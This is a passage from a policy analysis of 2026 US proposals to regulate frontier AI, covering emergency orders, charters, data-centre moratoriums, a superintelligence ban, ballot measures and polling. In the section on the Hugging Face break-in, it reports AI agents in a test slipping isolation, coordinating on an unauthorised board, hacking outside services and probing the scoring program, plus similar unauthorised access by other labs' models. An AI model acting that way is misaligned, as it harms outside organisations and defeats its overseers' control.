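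| Anthropic's draft bill | A court | A case that persuades a judge | The judge decides whether to order the stop |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Federal officials | Before release, that the developer hasn't shown a high-risk system is safe | The company needs reapproval every ten years |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of such a model. Covering internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a test in July.

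A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary can appoint someone else to hold the hearing, and must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order expires on 15 April unless the secretary has issued a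 final order, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order but must make a new written finding each time.

The company can't challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, unless it claims that the law is unconstitutional. It could lose its product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the secretary was right. If the secretary let the provisional order expire, no judge would consider that question. The whole Fable 5 suspension would have fitted within those six weeks.

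Even so, Anthropic would have fared better under the Act than it did under the export-control letter. The secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington could have overturned it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

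The Act also tries to close the route that Commerce used in June. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This largely answers Brookings's objection, but an official could still give a different reason for an export control, such as protecting military secrets, and say the Act didn't apply. A court would then have to decide whether the reason was genuine.

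Critics disagree about whether the emergency power is too narrow or too broad. *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the government would learn about many events but could act only on large ones. For example, developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary could stop a model only if a catastrophe was expected.

The Act defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A cautious secretary could therefore hold back a model for a long time by renewing the order every 90 days. A court might read the definition more strictly, but the company would have to wait for a final order to find out.

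Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training methods improved, the secretary could stop a model above the threshold but not an equally capable one trained with less compute that fell below it. An emergency order also would not reach anyone who had already downloaded an open model.

### A licence for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have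 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

This is a sensible way to get expert help without first building a large agency, but the developer hires its own inspector, who has a reason not to upset a client. The Act addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, an annual report by Congress's auditor, and loss of the licence if models an inspector has verified turn out to be unsafe. However, it also protects inspectors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so an inspector who was merely careless would be unlikely to be held liable.

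States would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce some of the federal duties.

Bullock judged the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same effort, to be the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful overall because it displaced so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act leaves alone laws that protect children and laws that don't single out AI developers. The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

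### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's approach, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could stop a model. In June they would have had to produce their evidence of the workaround, and Anthropic could have disputed it. This needn't be slow, because courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so when they have to. Requiring a judge's approval would also make it harder for a president to use safety as an excuse to punish a company he dislikes.

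But judges can't test models themselves, and the company usually knows far more about its product than the government. A court normally expects proof that irreparable harm is likely, which is hard to give when the harm is a forecast and nobody has a reliable test. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the secretary judge the risk and requiring the court to enforce the order without that proof. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making it hard for the government to stop its models, though that doesn't make the safeguard a bad one.

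ARI proposes a compromise in which officials would examine each developer from the outset, so they would already know something about a model when an emergency came. They could then act without waiting for a judge, subject to prompt judicial review afterward. This would avoid the FRONTIER Act's six-week gap.

ARI would also have a regulator set safety standards that could be raised but never lowered. This would stop a later administration from quietly weakening them, but it could also leave developers with a costly standard that proves useless. That is a real danger while the field's tests are still so immature.

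### A charter from Congress

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is by far the most ambitious of these proposals. She argues that harms to children, workers, privacy and public safety all come from the same business model, so Congress should address them together. She also argues that AI's harms can spread too fast for later punishment to work. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) calls the charter a "mandatory price of entry" to the industry.

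Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, while a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, as early versions of SB 1047 would have required. A company that broke the terms badly enough could lose its charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likened to a corporate death penalty.

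Many of the conditions have little to do with dangerous models. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and it couldn't run a search engine or a social network. Unions and public-interest groups would get seats on its board. Amazon, whose headquarters are in Jayapal's district, rents out computing power and makes its own AI models, so it would presumably have to give up one of those businesses.

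Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, supports the framework and points out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must already meet public terms before they do business. The charter would also address a weakness of the FRONTIER Act by requiring the company to show that its system was safe, so officials wouldn't have to wait for an emergency or prove that one was coming.

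It isn't clear that any company could meet the proposed charter's terms. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Jayapal wrote that the charter would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could "facilitate crime". A chatbot that writes good emails can help a fraudster, so a strict reading would rule out every general-purpose model. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a hospital that adapts a model for its own use would count as one.

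A specialised regulator grants national bank charters without a vote in Congress, but under Jayapal's plan Congress itself would decide on charters for the largest AI companies. The Second Bank of the United States is a closer precedent. Congress chartered it in 1816 for 20 years, but its renewal became a bitter political fight, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in 1832. If Congress had to approve OpenAI or Google every ten years, a company's future might depend on its political connections as much as on the safety of its models. Critics of licensing have long feared regulatory capture, and this would give companies even more reason to spend money on politicians.

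At the end of November the proposal, which Common Dreams called a bill, was still an outline with no legal text, like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the AI industry.

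## 2026: data-centre moratoriums and the bill to ban superintelligence

Jayapal's charter was an outline, but Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had already drafted legislation for two blunter measures. In March 2026 he proposed to stop companies building data centres for AI, and in September he proposed to ban superintelligence.

### A ban on building

Sanders announced the March bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, U.S. Senate, 2026), with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. The bill would ban starting an AI data centre, finishing one under construction or upgrading an existing one. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts, enough to power roughly 13,000 H100s, if they have the dense power supply or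 liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

The bill would let companies keep using their existing data centres, and it doesn't limit what they train there. Microsoft, for example, could keep training models at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, but it couldn't install newer chips there.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release as "safe and effective", the test Andrew Tutt borrowed from drug law ten years earlier. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

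These conditions have little legal force, because Congress can repeal the law whether or not they are met. They matter more as a political bargain, in which legislators who want new data centres must first accept licences for AI and a redistribution of its profits. This narrows the bill's support, because a Republican who fears losing control of AI might accept a pause but not the conditions for ending it. Also, nobody knows how to write a law that stops AI from displacing workers.

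The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said this would stop a global race to build an AI that destroys the planet. Probably no country has laws that meet all the bill's requirements, so the ban would at first apply everywhere, including Britain and Japan, which Biden's Diffusion Rule had exempted. American companies couldn't put the chips in new data centres in the United States either, so Nvidia would lose most of its market for them. Some governments might pass similar laws to get the chips, while others would probably buy Chinese ones.

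The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, covering its energy, water, noise, wages and finances, and could send inspectors. The government would learn nothing from this monitoring about the models a company was training.

### What the towns voted for

Local governments moved faster than Congress. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums by March, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, and on 3 November voters in ten states decided dozens of ballot measures on data centres.

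Counts of the measures differ, mostly because trackers covered different periods or published before all the results were in. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia found at least 50 for all of 2026. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reported that 47 had results by 4 November, and 46 of those favoured tighter limits. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a complete count for 3 November alone, when voters chose limits in 40 of 41 measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* relied on a tracker that listed 45 measures, but five of those had no results when the article was published. Counting only the measures that "passed" can also mislead, because some asked voters to permit data centres.

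The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there decided against requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts only about six places that voted for outright bans, despite its headline. Two of them, Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, did so with 76% and 77% of the vote. A ten-year ban in Kansas covers data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Many of the other measures are much milder. National Law Review found that most often they cap electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and that some limits last only 180 days.

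A 25-megawatt cap does little to prevent dangerous AI. It allows about 17,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's training in five weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

But most of these voters weren't trying to prevent dangerous AI. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Campaigners also objected to pollution, especially in Black neighbourhoods near Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, and to having no say in what companies built. An Ohio professor quoted in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas had the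 same worries about electricity. Landes argues persuasively in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) that these were decisions about permits and costs, and that it is wrong to treat them as support for banning superintelligence.

The total number of votes was also small. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, so they were most likely to appear where opposition had already organised.

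Local limits have not slowed the industry much yet. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. National Law Review points out that owners of existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

### Why ControlAI opposes a data-centre ban

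ControlAI, the London group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, does not want the United States to ban data centres. Its paper *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues that companies unable to build more data centres would spend their money on better training methods instead. As those methods improved, the companies could train increasingly powerful models without new data centres. The paper cites an estimate that training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that training an equivalent model now costs $73.

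The example somewhat overstates their case, because part of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which a moratorium on upgrades would keep out of existing data centres. But they are right that methods would keep improving. Companies could also build abroad, which the export ban in Sanders's bill addresses but a purely domestic moratorium would not.

Their other objection is that a ban on data centres would be unilateral disarmament. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as chips and today's models, which have military, scientific and commercial uses. They think any country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable machine threatens its owner too. But a country that gives up precursors on its own weakens itself and has to hope that others follow. They would therefore restrict precursors through agreements that take effect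 only once enough countries have joined.

The distinction is sensible, but it leaves a national ban on superintelligence with little to enforce. Officials can see data centres and count chips, but they can't tell whether a research project will produce superintelligence. If the necessary countries never joined an agreement on precursors, companies could keep developing them until someone built superintelligence.

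### The break-in at Hugging Face

People who feared losing control of AI got an example in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could hack. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

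METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes some of the messages, including "We should obey collective". The quoted messages are alarming, but they are a handful chosen from tens of thousands. The office also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July, a gap of nine days at most, unless the agents had escaped some time before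 they reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures that summer. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

In 2023, opponents of licensing could say that a model escaping its developer's control was only a forecast. After July 2026, they had to argue about what the escapes proved. They could say that nobody had died and that better-secured tests would have prevented the attacks, but supporters could answer that some of the world's best-funded AI companies had failed to secure their tests within the same few months.

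The incident is much better evidence for controls on development than for a ban on superintelligence, because the agents were clearly not superintelligent. It happened inside OpenAI, so requiring approval only before release would have been too late to prevent it.

### The developers ask to slow down

The companies' leaders also began to call for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Earlier that month Altman had said "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams. Neither Altman nor Amodei had signed the 2023 pause letter.

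Sen. Bernie Sanders's office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to keep its promise. The complaint was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced on 18 August that it was pausing part of its training for two weeks, but fairer to Anthropic, which in February had dropped its pledge to pause, as Semafor reported at the time.

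Sanders used the developers' statements to argue for restrictions. He told reporters that if developers admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The statements also weakened the objection that only outsiders who don't understand AI want to slow it down. But Amodei's three steps did not include a ban, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to ETV Bharat, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

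Companies that want to slow down have a good reason to ask for a law, since any company that stops alone falls behind. But a slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, so the old suspicion of regulatory capture applies here too. A law that stops every company above the same threshold would be harder to dismiss as regulatory capture than a private agreement between the leaders.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

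Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. According to Landes, it is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause large models, with a licensing scheme to follow the pause.

The pause would cover models trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, any company building or selling such models would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, 2026,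 *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Their company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. SB 1047, by comparison, relied mainly on fines and damages.

The condition for ending the pause is clearer than "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" in the 2023 letter, but it depends heavily on politics because the president nominates the head of a cabinet department and the Senate has to confirm the choice. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republicans objected to the bureau's powers. A similar dispute over the new department could extend the pause for years. A president who disliked regulation and refused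 to staff the department would also keep the strictest rule in force.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is also low. Biden's order, SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act all used 10^26, which is ten times higher. A company with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 in 29 days, halfway through the GPT-4 run in the earlier example. Developers had already passed that level many times by 2025, so the pause would block training runs of a size they had already completed, as well as larger ones.

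Yet it would permit models like DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third as many operations to train, and the permitted models would grow stronger as training methods improved. This would matter little in a short pause, but much more if the pause lasted through a dispute over appointments.

Sanders's moratorium bill would stop companies from adding data centres but let them train any model in existing ones. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop the largest training runs but let companies keep building data centres. This would create a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that could be used for much larger training runs if the ban ended. Passing both bills would reduce the overhang but cost the industry much more than either alone.

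### Which models would be illegal?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the 20 days between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under the bill as introduced, according to Stan, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count.

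| | Summary of 3 September | Bill as introduced on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| How widely | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Separate test of danger | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Existing models at risk | Probably the leading chatbots | Arguably the leading chatbots, if the comparison is with an average person |

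The earlier wording could easily have covered models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that matches human ability across most mental work, which is roughly what the summary proposed to outlaw. Older chatbots can also translate, write programs and answer exam questions as well as most adults, which is arguably a broad range of tasks.

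The later wording is narrower, but it still depends on which humans and which tasks a court chooses. GPT-6 Astra may well outperform an average adult on most written tests. It would be much harder to show that it outperforms specialists at their own work in most fields, or ordinary employees at learning a job over several months. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that Astra, run with the testers' standard software, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. If lawmakers mean the best human experts, as the Future of Life Institute's statement does, they need to write that into the bill.

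This vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in an open letter, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids. A researcher can measure whether a training run has passed 10^25 operations, but can't be sure before a model exists whether it will exceed "human cognitive performance". The separate test of danger is no easier to apply, since nobody could safely run it.

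Another provision might affect existing models more directly. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because researchers have already caught existing models deceiving people in tests. The characteristics are a sensible list for the new department to investigate, but banning systems with any of them might leave few frontier models legal.

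### Arguments over the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that companies shouldn't decide how much risk everyone else has to accept. Casar said relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". He was also concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human help, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If that process became fast, officials might have no time to respond after the first sign of trouble, which is the best reason to act before anyone builds a superintelligence.

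Some employees of AI companies supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and that nobody should be taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, who works as a software engineer for Google DeepMind but stressed that he wasn't speaking for the company, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These employees' opinions deserve attention because they know the technology well and have a financial reason to stay quiet. But we can't tell from a few signatures what most of their colleagues think, and a software engineer has no special method for estimating the chance of extinction.

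In a speech to the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and promised not to stifle something he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He was using "superintelligence" as his new name for all AI, so he wasn't addressing whether anyone should build a machine that people can't control.

His objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because the pause would stop useful models as well as dangerous ones while China could continue training. Casar replied that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That is largely fair, since specialised scientific models usually need far less than 10^25 operations, though researchers also use the big general models. Sanders compared the problem of China to Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Gorbachev, and the bill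 would require the new department to seek international agreements. But the domestic pause would begin before anyone had negotiated one, and Casar acknowledged that some in the industry objected to this. By ControlAI's reasoning, a pause at 10^25 operations also restricts precursors, so it has the same fault as the data-centre ban.

Some of the sponsors' allies were reluctant to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also wanted an agreement with China, on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is closer to a monitoring regime than a ban. On the day Sanders announced his bill, a Democrat and a Republican in the House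 proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the federal standards body NIST publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

### After the midterms

Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they did in November. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded by calling for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes reported that both versions of the bill were still in committee. Both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

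Even a united Democratic Party would probably need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump would then be very likely to veto the bill, given his promise to encourage superintelligence. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would mean 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat.

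Democrats aren't united, either. Slade and colleagues, who write for a group that campaigns against the industry, found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres. Even if all 47 sat in the House, they would be far short of the 218 votes needed. Supporting a moratorium also doesn't commit them to banning superintelligence. Fox 2 Detroit noted that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, was outspoken about data centres during his campaign.

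Democratic leaders have treated the subject as less urgent than the sponsors want. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one.

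Milder bills have a better chance. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation that aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up America's lead.

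Moratoriums on data centres may advance sooner in the states, where Trump has no veto. Democrats won six more governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments. One of the new governors, Gina Hinojosa of Texas, promised to immediately halt new data centres in her state, which already has more than 400.

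## Polls, lobbying and elections: what they show about support

Surveys since 2023 suggest that most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly and obey more rules. There is much less evidence that this decides how they vote, or that they have firm views on particular measures such as licences. Hinojosa's victory in Texas can therefore give an exaggerated impression of how much American voters want strict rules for AI and punish politicians who refuse them.

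### Surveys since 2023

Within days of the 2023 pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked about a pause, and other organisations later asked about slowing, regulating or banning advanced AI. Some of these organisations wanted a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for slower development, and the Future of Life Institute organised both that letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Gallup's partner in 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership in technology. The Pew Research Center takes no position on policy. Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute are non-profit research groups.

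| Date | Who asked | Sample (US) | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% support |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Support a pause on AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Mid-2023 | Sentience Institute | About 1,100 adults | Support a ban on AI smarter than humans? | 63% support |
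| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| August 2024 | Pew | 5,410 adults | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% worry more about not far enough, 21% about too far |
| April–May 2025 | Gallup | 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
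| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |

The cautious answer was the most popular in every poll, regardless of who ran it. But the 64% in the last row combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't show majority support for the ban alone. The closest result on licensing comes from Rethink Priorities, which found that about 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs. None of the questions in the table covers tracking chips or checking who rents them.

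### How the wording changes the answer

YouGov found 69% support for a pause after telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Its other wordings that month produced 58–61% support. Rethink Priorities found only 51%, perhaps because it used wording that it considered more neutral. The samples also differed, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but an 18-point gap between polls taken within a month suggests that many people had no settled opinion.

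Rival polls on California's SB 1047 gave very different results. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times in July and August 2024 and found 59%, 65% and 70% in favour. Its question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. It told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop models, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave California. The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, because the bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted almost every start-up. Still, its poll shows that support for an unfamiliar bill can fall sharply once people hear the case against it.

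Mentioning a race with other countries doesn't necessarily turn people against caution. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the institute also told them that this approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which gave them a security reason for caution. A fairer question would have added that China might overtake the United States in the meantime.

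Gallup's question did mention a drawback, slower AI development, and 80% accepted it. Slower development is easy to accept because most people wouldn't notice it. Fewer might agree if the question mentioned lost jobs, as the Chamber of Commerce's did.

### Does anyone vote on it?

Exit polls from November 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In the NBC News poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the combined 56% as referring to AI and data centres together. Yet Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely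 drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

A voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick a single issue, the largest share chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Voters can also disapprove of AI without making it a priority. Buchanan's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

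Much of the evidence is about data centres, so Lau and colleagues go too far in writing that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". NBC found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that even most Republicans would. The ballot measures also suggest opposition to data centres, but they are a poor national sample. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio.

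In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed a local data centre, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

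The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or some people may have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates they already liked were attacking them. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to keep campaigning on data centres, so it had a reason to publicise that number.

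### Lobbyists and campaign committees

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that figure covers all its lobbying, not just AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying on AI that year, up from 458 in 2023. Lobbyists disclose the subject they worked on but not which side they took, so these totals don't show how much was spent opposing regulation.

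Election spending was much larger, and it went to both sides. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light federal rules that override state laws. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Argument explains that it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that frightened legislators by running ads against the industry's critics.

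Public First, a rival network, supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that none of that money was spent on elections. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

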